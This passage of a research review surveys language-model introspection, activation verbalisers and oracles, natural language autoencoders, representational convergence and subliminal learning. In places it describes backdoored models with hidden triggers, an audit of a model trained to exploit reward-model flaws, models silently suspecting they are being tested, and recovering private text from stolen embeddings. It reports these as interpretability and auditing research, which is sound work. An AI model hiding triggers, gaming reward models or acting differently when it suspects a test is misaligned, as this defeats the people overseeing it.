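Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models almost never reported a thought when there was none. Models with only pretraining raised many false alarms, and none had a success rate higher than its false alarm rate, so Lindsey concluded that the ability depends on later training.

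In another experiment, he made the model appear to have answered "bread" to a question about a crooked painting. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the direction for "bread" into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. The acceptance is good evidence that the self-report depends on an internal state. The invented reason is a confabulation, a fluent claim that nothing in the state or the input supports.

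Other researchers have repeated the injection test on models whose weights anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false alarms in 30 control trials on a Qwen model and 50 on a Llama model. But both models often detected an injection and named the wrong concept, with apples a common wrong answer.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 38.2% of injections on average. It detected 55 concepts, including garlic and thunderstorms, at least 90% of the time, and never detected 63 others, including irony, karma, pillows and mirrors. Even with the easiest concepts, it named the right one in only about two thirds of the trials in which it detected an injection.

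A model's answers may understate what it detects. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while a Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped before asking about it. Signs of detection appeared in the middle layers but weakened in the last ones. The paper also cites a result in which removing directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Some of the low scores may therefore come from a trained reluctance to claim such experiences.

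*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and examines what that detection consists of. A model might react to an irregularity and report it without representing its own state as such, just as a driver can hear that something is wrong with an engine without knowing anything about engines. *Latent Introspection* cites evidence for this simpler explanation. Models that pass the injection test can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matched change to their input.

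### Stating a rule that nobody spelled out

An injected concept lasts for one conversation, whereas fine-tuning allows a test of whether a model can describe something it has learned.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned models on the distances between well-known cities and "City 50337". Nothing in the training data identified the city as Paris, but a model could afterwards name it and answer other questions about it. They also trained models on inputs and outputs of an unknown function, and some could then write its definition. The results were unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated rules.

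This is a bigger change of form than reversing "A is B", which fine-tuned models often fail to do. The model may succeed here because it already has a detailed representation of Paris, including its distance from other cities. Fine-tuning then only has to connect the new name to that representation, which makes everything the model has learned about Paris available. The model has no such representation of an invented film director.

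In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of choosing risky gambles over safe ones. None of the examples named this habit, but the model then described its attitude to risk with words such as "bold". Another version, trained to write code with security holes, rated its own code as less secure. Some versions had a backdoor, a habit that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. These models sometimes correctly reported having one, but by default they couldn't state the trigger.

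The researchers know what the habit is because they trained the model to have it, and they can measure it in the model's behaviour. But the model could describe the habit correctly without observing itself. Training on gambles may strengthen a general association with risk that affects everything the model writes, including its descriptions of itself.

### Privileged access

A model may also describe itself correctly because it is good at guessing what similar models do. To rule this out, researchers test whether the model describes itself better than another model describes it, an advantage called privileged access.

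Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models can report on their own knowledge of English in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model shows some of this knowledge by giving "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here". It can also answer a direct question about which sentence is correct. The answers and the probabilities usually agree, but that could be because both match correct English. The researchers therefore compared pairs of models. If model A's answers draw on its own knowledge, they should predict A's probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model B. The researchers found no such advantage across 21 models.

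In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character, and trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with more fine-tuning, its predictions tended to change to match. It did not do well on tasks that required predicting longer answers.

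The two results are compatible because Song tested models as they were, while Binder trained them for the task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one kind of question rather than reveal an existing general ability. An installed mechanism would be enough for someone who wants a working account of a network, provided its answers are true.

### Training on questions with known answers

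Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what happens inside a network. They called the network under study the target and the model that describes it the explainer. They used three kinds of question:

| Question | How they established the right answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | They used existing descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features. |
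| What would the target output if an activation came from a different sentence? | They made the swap and recorded the output. |
| Would the target's answer change if a hint were missing from the prompt? | They removed the hint and recorded the answer. |

The second and third kinds of answer are facts about the target's behaviour, but the first kind is only as good as the reference descriptions, some of which are poor. When the researchers examined 100 answers with the lowest score, they blamed the explainer for only 27%. Most of the other low scores came from bad reference descriptions, inconsistent scoring or features that are rarely active.

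For questions about features, the target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers tried five models as the explainer. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's input in place of a word and fine-tuned the explainer to describe the feature. They then tested it on new features, whole activations, and differences between two activations. To score a description, they had another model use it to predict how active the direction would be on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

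| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with its coordinates matched to the target's | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| No explainer, only the description of the most similar known feature | 33.7 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

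A copy of the target did much better than a model nearly nine times its size. The copy also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35%.

But Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor, did just as well as the copy. The larger model improved a great deal once the researchers trained a map from the target's coordinates to its own. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from sharing the target's coordinates, which an unrelated model has to learn, rather than from being the same model.

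Each model was better than the other at predicting the results of swapping activations in itself. With Qwen as the target, Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama was exactly right 48.6% of the time and Qwen 41.7%. But when the researchers withheld the activation, the models explaining themselves still scored 59.9% (Qwen) and 45.2% (Llama), more than the other model scored with it. A copy of the target probably completes sentences much as the target does, and can use this similarity to predict the target's output without reading its internal state.

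With hints, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself (33.1% versus 18.2%). Belinda Li and colleagues still see a kind of privileged access, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. This is a weaker kind than explaining oneself better than an outside observer can, which Llama did not do here.

#### Keeping the describer identical to the described

Training changes the explainer's weights but not the target's, so the explainer ends up as a different model from the one it describes. Belinda Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The explainer is closer to Minsky's miniature scientist, who observes another part of the mind, although the explainer began as a copy of the model it describes.

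Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoided the problem by freezing the whole model. They trained only a small adapter that prepares an activation for insertion into the model's input:

adapted vector = α × activation + b,

where α is a single number and b is a fixed vector. For Llama 3.1 8B this means 4,097 trained values. On new topics from Wikipedia, the model's best description out of six led a search system straight to the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 1% before training.

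About 85% of the improvement came from the vector b. This looks suspicious because b is the same for every activation, so it can't carry information about any particular one. Pepper and colleagues therefore trained an adapter on labels in capital letters. The results suggest that b mostly sets the style of the answer, while the activation supplies its content.

Another test used questions with an unstated step, such as which country the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born in. The adapter's descriptions named the unstated answer, such as Pablo Neruda, in 91.0% of 500 questions. A question counted if the name appeared in a description from any of many layers and word positions, and a single description contained it only about 4% of the time. The model that writes the descriptions has also learned who wrote the book, so it could have produced "Pablo Neruda" from an activation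 that encoded only the title, even if answering the question had never involved that step.

### Asking an activation a question

An Activation Oracle is a verbaliser that takes activations and a question about them, and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions.** A model has been told to act like a pirate, for example, and the oracle has to answer questions about how it will behave.
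- **Yes-or-no questions.** The activations come from a text such as a film review, and the oracle has to say whether the review is positive.
- **Missing text.** The oracle gets the activations for up to 20 words or pieces of words, and has to write the text that came just before or after.

The third kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Adding it improved the oracles on most tests, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

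The hardest test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The researchers gave the oracle a version's activations and asked for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. The researchers chose the words, so they knew the correct answers. The result is more impressive than 21% sounds, because the word was not in the prompt and the oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, which had not been taught a secret word.

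The other 79% of its answers were wrong, and the oracle gave them in the same confident form. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested five ways of estimating how far to trust an answer on this task. If an auditor can list the possible words, the best method is to have the oracle score each one. If not, the auditor can ask 20 times and see how often the answers agree. Five secret words with known answers were enough to turn that agreement into a reliable probability.

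*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports an attempt to improve the method by using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once. The paper describes these changes as a partial remedy and predicts that larger gains will come only from a better version of the task that needs no labels.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A verbaliser is a language model with a great deal of knowledge of its own. Suppose the target reads "the currency of the United States", and the verbaliser, given the target's activations, answers "dollar". The activations may have encoded "dollar", or they may have encoded only the words of the prompt and the verbaliser supplied the answer from its own knowledge.

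Millicent Li, Alberto Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that a standard test can't distinguish these cases. On six kinds of factual question, a trained verbaliser with access to Llama's activations was right 64% of the time on average, and so was the same type of model when it saw only the text of the prompt. With another model, Ministral, the version that saw only the text was right more often, at 68% against 61%. The researchers also trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and a model that read the reconstruction answered most of the questions about as well as the verbaliser.

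They then separated the two sources of knowledge by using invented people, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done. They fine-tuned a target, but not the verbaliser, on facts about these people, including their favourite food and country of origin. In one version, the facts were what a reader might expect from the names, and the verbaliser often got the country right. In a second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. Accuracy dropped close to zero, and the verbaliser's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third, the answers were made-up words, and no method got any right.

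Millicent Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the verbaliser had learned the facts and the target had not. The verbaliser was still right between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. They take this as evidence that it was answering from what it had learned itself. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, because each question had at most ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time.

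Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles had not learned the facts either, and had to answer open questions from activations produced by little more than a name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The oracles therefore read some knowledge that is only in the target's weights, but they miss most of it. This may be partly because of how the targets encoded the facts. The targets answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been in a form that anything could read easily.

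A subtler problem is that a verbaliser may draw conclusions that the model did not. In a summary of the work on oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but has not drawn that conclusion. An oracle that reads the same clues might draw it, and its answer would then misdescribe the model even though it was right about the user. Linear probes carry less of this risk because they compute only a weighted sum, which allows little reasoning.

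### Turning an activation into text and back

The methods so far need questions whose answers somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a round trip. Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model:

1. The verbaliser takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
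2. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation.
3. The training program measures the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.
4. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions.

In symbols,

loss = average of ‖activation − reconstruction‖².

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

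variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the system explains 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 70% of the variance.

Unmodified copies of the target write nonsense at first because they have never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, for which they gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it to describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. The systems explained 30–40% of the variance after the warm start and 60–80% after full training.

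The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalisers' text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To check for a hidden code in the finished systems, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the texts' meaning rather than their exact wording.

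#### How often the texts are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by having another model pick out claims about the input and check them against it. The verbalisers made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. When the target read a passage about Korean history, for example, the verbaliser's text named a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Another text, about a rhyming couplet, quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the prompt.

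Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. The check covers only claims about the input, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking.

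*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved in three open models. The paper also identifies a kind of information that can't lower the loss. Suppose an activation is a single number that can be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The text "not zero" is informative, but the best reconstruction from it is 0, the average of −1 and 1, which is also the best guess without any text. Distinguishing zero from the other two values therefore doesn't lower the verbaliser's loss.

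#### Identifying is not describing

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. The phrase "the morning star" identifies Venus even though Venus is not a star. The reconstructor can likewise produce the correct activation from a false sentence, as long as the verbaliser uses that sentence consistently.

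*How robust are natural language autoencoders* has since described an extreme case, a system for the small model Qwen2.5 7B that was given entirely implausible descriptions in its warm start. After training, the system reconstructed activations almost as accurately as one with a normal warm start, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Translating these statements into French wouldn't expose the code, because the code is in their meaning. The plausibility of an ordinary verbaliser's texts must therefore come largely from Claude's guesses in the warm start, so it is weak evidence that the texts are true.

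*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found the same weakness in single claims. It tests a claim by reversing it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Some claims mattered to the reconstruction even though they were false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the system did.

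These objections show that the reconstruction score is not evidence that an ordinary text is correct. They don't establish how often such texts are correct, which would take other evidence to determine.

### Checking the text by other means

Researchers can test a description by changing it and seeing whether the model changes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's description mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The edited description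 contained both words, so the intervention may have made the model more likely to use them without changing a plan.

A second edit avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. It usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose one. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

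The best check on the descriptions came from the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the one obvious cue in the message, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would switch to and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

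Anthropic also uses the method in safety testing, to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Because the suspicion can't be observed directly, the researchers made test prompts more realistic and, separately, pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. The measured suspicion either moved in the expected direction or didn't move. That supports using the measure to compare tests, but it doesn't mean that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems.

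The researchers tested the verbaliser on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive, so the correct answer was known. The model had been trained on invented research about the flaws of reward models and had learned to exploit those flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor without access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts when it could use the verbaliser, and in less than 3% with other tools.

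The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained the invented research. It could have mentioned reward models from memory, as Millicent Li's verbalisers answered from their own knowledge. But memory probably doesn't fully explain the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a second system on a later layer of the same model, and its descriptions mentioned the chocolate and other habits but not the reward models behind them. Both systems started with the same knowledge, so the difference probably came from the activations they read.

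## Moving knowledge from one network to another

Belinda Li and colleagues made a large model much better at describing a smaller one by training a map from the smaller model's coordinates to the larger model's. Such a map can work only if the two networks arrange their representations similarly. If separately trained networks usually do this, one could use what another has learned without repeating all of its training.

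### Lining up two sets of coordinates

Suppose two networks each encode an animal as two numbers. Network A places "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1). Network B places "cat" at (0, 1) and "dog" at (−1, 0). A's vector for a dog is B's vector for a cat, so B can't use A's vectors as they are. But rotating A's vectors a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes every (x, y) to (−y, x), gives B's vectors for the same animals.

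We can also test the rotation by giving B a new word. If A places "fox" at (1, 1), B should place it at (−1, 1). If it does, both networks relate foxes to cats and dogs in the same way. If B places it at (1, 1) instead, the rotation may fit only the two animals we used to find it.

The check needs new items because a flexible map can fit almost anything. In two dimensions, a map that can stretch and skew as well as rotate has four adjustable numbers, enough to carry "cat" and "dog" to any two points. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, it has a million, enough to fit 1,000 unrelated pairs perfectly. A rotation in two dimensions has only one adjustable number, its angle, which "cat" fixes, so "dog" can be used to test the map.

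We can also compare the networks without a map. We measure how similar two vectors are by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products. In both A and B, this gives 1 for "fox" and "cat" and 1 for "fox" and "dog". Rotating a network's vectors changes their coordinates but not these similarities.

### Joining the halves of two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used it as follows:

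1. They froze two trained networks.
2. They took the lower layers of one network, the sender, and the upper layers of the other, the receiver.
3. They put a small linear layer between them and trained only that layer, using labelled examples of the receiver's task.
4. They measured how often the stitched network was wrong on new examples.

The result is a stitching penalty:

penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the receiver on its own.

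If the receiver misclassifies 7% of photographs and the stitched network 9%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means the receiver's upper layers make fewer errors with the sender's lower layers than with their own. The receiver's upper layers never change, whereas Yosinski and colleagues retrained the layers above the ones they copied.

Bansal and colleagues could join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another at any layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points, even though the two had started from different random weights and could be very different inside. The penalty was at most about 5 points when the lower layers came from a network trained on photographs without labels and the upper layers from one trained with labels. Lower layers trained on 25,000 photographs improved a network that had trained on 10,000. In another test, the first half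 of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well as the receiving network's own layers for sorting photographs into ten classes. Lenc and Vedaldi had found something similar with a network trained on objects and one trained on places, though the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

#### Why a successful join can mislead

A low penalty doesn't prove that the two networks hold the same knowledge, because the stitching layer is trained to produce right answers, not to reproduce the receiver's usual activations. If the sender's layers already distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, the stitching layer needs only one activation that makes the receiver output "cat" and another that makes it output "dog". The receiver may normally rely on whiskers and ears, but the stitching layer doesn't have to pass on any information about them.

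In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a stitching layer to feed the output of a late layer in one small image network into a much earlier layer of another, and still got high accuracy. Layers that far apart should be doing different work, so the researchers suspect that the stitching layer produces unfamiliar activations that happen to give similar results.

To check that the stitching layer wasn't learning the whole task by itself, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. But this control doesn't test the receiver. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports a case in which the receiver, a network for classifying pictures of celebrities, had only random weights. Features from a network trained on ImageNet still worked in its highest layers, with a relative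 loss in accuracy of only 3%. Since the receiver had learned nothing, the two networks could not have shared any learned knowledge.

*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes zero-shot stitching, which avoids the problem by using no trained stitching layer. The method replaces each activation with a list of its similarities to the activations for a fixed set of reference inputs. With "cat" and "dog" as references, "fox" becomes (1, 1) in both A and B. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which such lists let the first part of a network trained on English work with the second part of one trained on French. Because no stitching layer could have learned the task, this is better evidence that the networks arrange things alike.

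### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks become more alike as they improve. They hypothesize that networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave.

To measure how alike two networks are, they compare neighbourhoods. For each item in a collection, they list the k items with the most similar vectors in one network, and do the same in the other:

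score for one item = number of items on both lists ÷ k.

If the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are "fox", "dog" and "rabbit" in one network and "dog", "fox" and "sofa" in the other, the score is 2/3. The average over all items is 1 if every neighbourhood matches, and about k divided by the size of the collection if the networks are unrelated.

Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar neighbourhoods. To compare vision networks with language models, Huh and colleagues gave the vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the captions to language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, which with k at 10 means sharing an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 neighbours.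 The researchers left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with much left to explain.

They expect convergence because few representations suit many tasks at once, and larger networks are more likely to find them. They also give a mathematical argument for one family of training methods, which teach a network to tell things that occur together from things that don't. At its best, such a network makes

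similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant.

If lemons and yellow objects occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.4. The value is the same whether it is calculated from photographs or from sentences, provided that each records every event completely. Real photographs and sentences leave things out. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph.

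### How much of the agreement survives

Size alone can make two networks look more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures give higher scores to vectors with more dimensions, even when the vectors are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

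To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. This gave a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. They then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score was below the threshold. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

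The correction removed most of the evidence from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once. With CKA, one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks come to represent the same things as neighbours, but not at the same distances from each other.

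Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so a vision network and a language model both pick it. With millions of pictures, the vision network may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same model of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the collection's size alone doesn't explain the drop.

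The score held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, so agreement at that scale is about broad categories. Adding detail to captions brought text and pictures closer together only until the captions reached about 100–250 words. In Huh's results, better language models agreed more with vision networks. Recent language models no longer followed this trend when Koepke and colleagues measured their ability on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

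Some similarity between networks comes from their design, not from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA score of 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates CKA, among other measures, so these numbers may overstate how alike the untrained models are. Even so, a high score is weak evidence of shared knowledge unless it is compared with the score for untrained networks.

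It is also unclear what the networks would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that the evidence for convergence is overwhelming but finds no consensus about its end point. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical of the hypothesis and warns that apparent representations of the same thing may be spurious correlations. It calls for tests of what representations do in a working system, which similarity scores don't measure.

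### Translating without matched examples

Search tools often use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and place similar texts close together. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from one embedding model to another without knowing any pairs of vectors that represented the same text.

In the two-dimensional example, this would mean finding the rotation using A's and B's points without their names. Every rotation would fit equally well if the points formed an even ring, but perhaps only one would fit if they formed an irregular shape, with a dense cluster on one side and a gap on the other.

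Their system, vec2vec, passes each vector through a shared space on its way from one model to the other. Its training combines several goals:

- A second network learns to tell translated vectors from the other model's real ones, and vec2vec learns to make the two indistinguishable.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should end up where it started.
- Two texts should be as similar after translation as before.

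Without the round trip, or without the rule about similarities, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They translated vectors for new texts and looked for the closest match among 8,192 of the other model's own vectors. Across 20 pairings of five text models, the closest match was the right text between 82% and 100% of the time. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was between 0.74 and 0.92. Six of the pairings are weak evidence because the models shared an underlying design, and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other 14, untranslated vectors did no better than guessing.

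The method is much less reliable on data unlike its training data. On hospital records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of models. When one of the two models was CLIP, which had also learned from images, the share ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of data. Only 1% of matches were correct with 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, though 50,000 raised this to 81%. Training is also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

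Even imperfect translations can expose private information. Someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model could translate them into the space of a known one, then use existing tools for that model to turn them back into text. In a test on 50 company emails, a language model judged that this revealed something about the content of up to 80% of them, depending on the pair of models.

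But vec2vec moves only what a model has encoded about a particular text. If the sending model encodes dental records well, the receiving model gets a good vector for each record whose vector someone translates. It doesn't get better at encoding other dental records itself, because that skill stays in the sending model's weights.

### Learning from a teacher's outputs

Distillation can transfer the skill. A student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs, so the two need not share any internal coordinates. The outputs can also be more informative than human labels. If a teacher gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a wolf, 28% a husky and 2% a cat, the student can learn that huskies look like wolves, which it couldn't learn from the label "wolf" alone. The small versions of DINOv3 learned from the large one in a similar way. Distillation supports Minsky's expectation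 that an observer can learn a lot about a network from its behaviour, although the student, which is the observer here, ends up as opaque as the teacher.

A student can also pick up things that have no obvious connection with what it is trained to imitate. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated their experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as pandas, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about pandas, on 10,000 of the lists.

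In many cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than a student trained on lists from an ordinary model did. The effect was stronger for politicians. After training on lists from a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the student trained on an ordinary model's lists. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, but less strongly than lists of numbers.

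A simple classifier could barely distinguish between ordinary lists and those written by the network that preferred pandas. Its AUC was 0.53, where guessing would give 0.5, though a better classifier might do better. People reading the lists would learn nothing about pandas, so the preference passed from one network to another without being described.

Transmission was also erratic. When the teacher's favourite was the elephant, dog or tiger, Qwen became less likely to name it. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected lists of single digits to carry less of the hidden signal than lists of three-digit numbers, because they leave less room for it, but they carried more. Only about half of Qwen's answers about animals still named a single animal as requested. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also become more likely to show traits related to the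 teacher's.

#### Why the same numbers might mean nothing to another network

One hypothesis is that a model can't make one word more likely without also making some unrelated words more likely. Suppose a model adds an internal quantity h to its score for the digit 7 and 2h to its score for "panda". Instructing the teacher to love pandas raises its h from 0 to 1, so the teacher writes slightly more 7s. A student can match the teacher's lists by raising its own h to 1, which also adds 2 to its score for "panda". If the student instead changes a weight that affects only the digit 7, it matches the lists equally well, but its score for "panda" stays the same.

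The method of fine-tuning seems to influence which of these happens. Researchers often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a restricted change to them:

new weights = old weights + (α/r) × B × A.

B and A are two thin grids of trained numbers, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex that change can be. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a change of rank 8 requires training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that preferences passed best at middling ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. They passed weakly or not at all at very low or very high ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. This fits the idea that a student with more freedom can match the teacher's numbers without picking up its preference.

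The preference also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen student trained with its standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen", mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it. When Nief and colleagues applied the change from training only while the model processed the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained for the preferences they tested.

If the hypothesis is right, traits should pass mainly between networks that share a starting point. In a network with different weights, the quantity that raises 7 might also raise "tulip", so the panda lover's lists would pass on a different preference or none. The threshold copied between toy units in the first section had the same problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues always started the teacher and the student from the same model, so their results don't test this prediction. They do show that a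 shared start isn't enough, since a Ministral student learned almost nothing about its teacher's preferences.

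## Teaching people what a network knows

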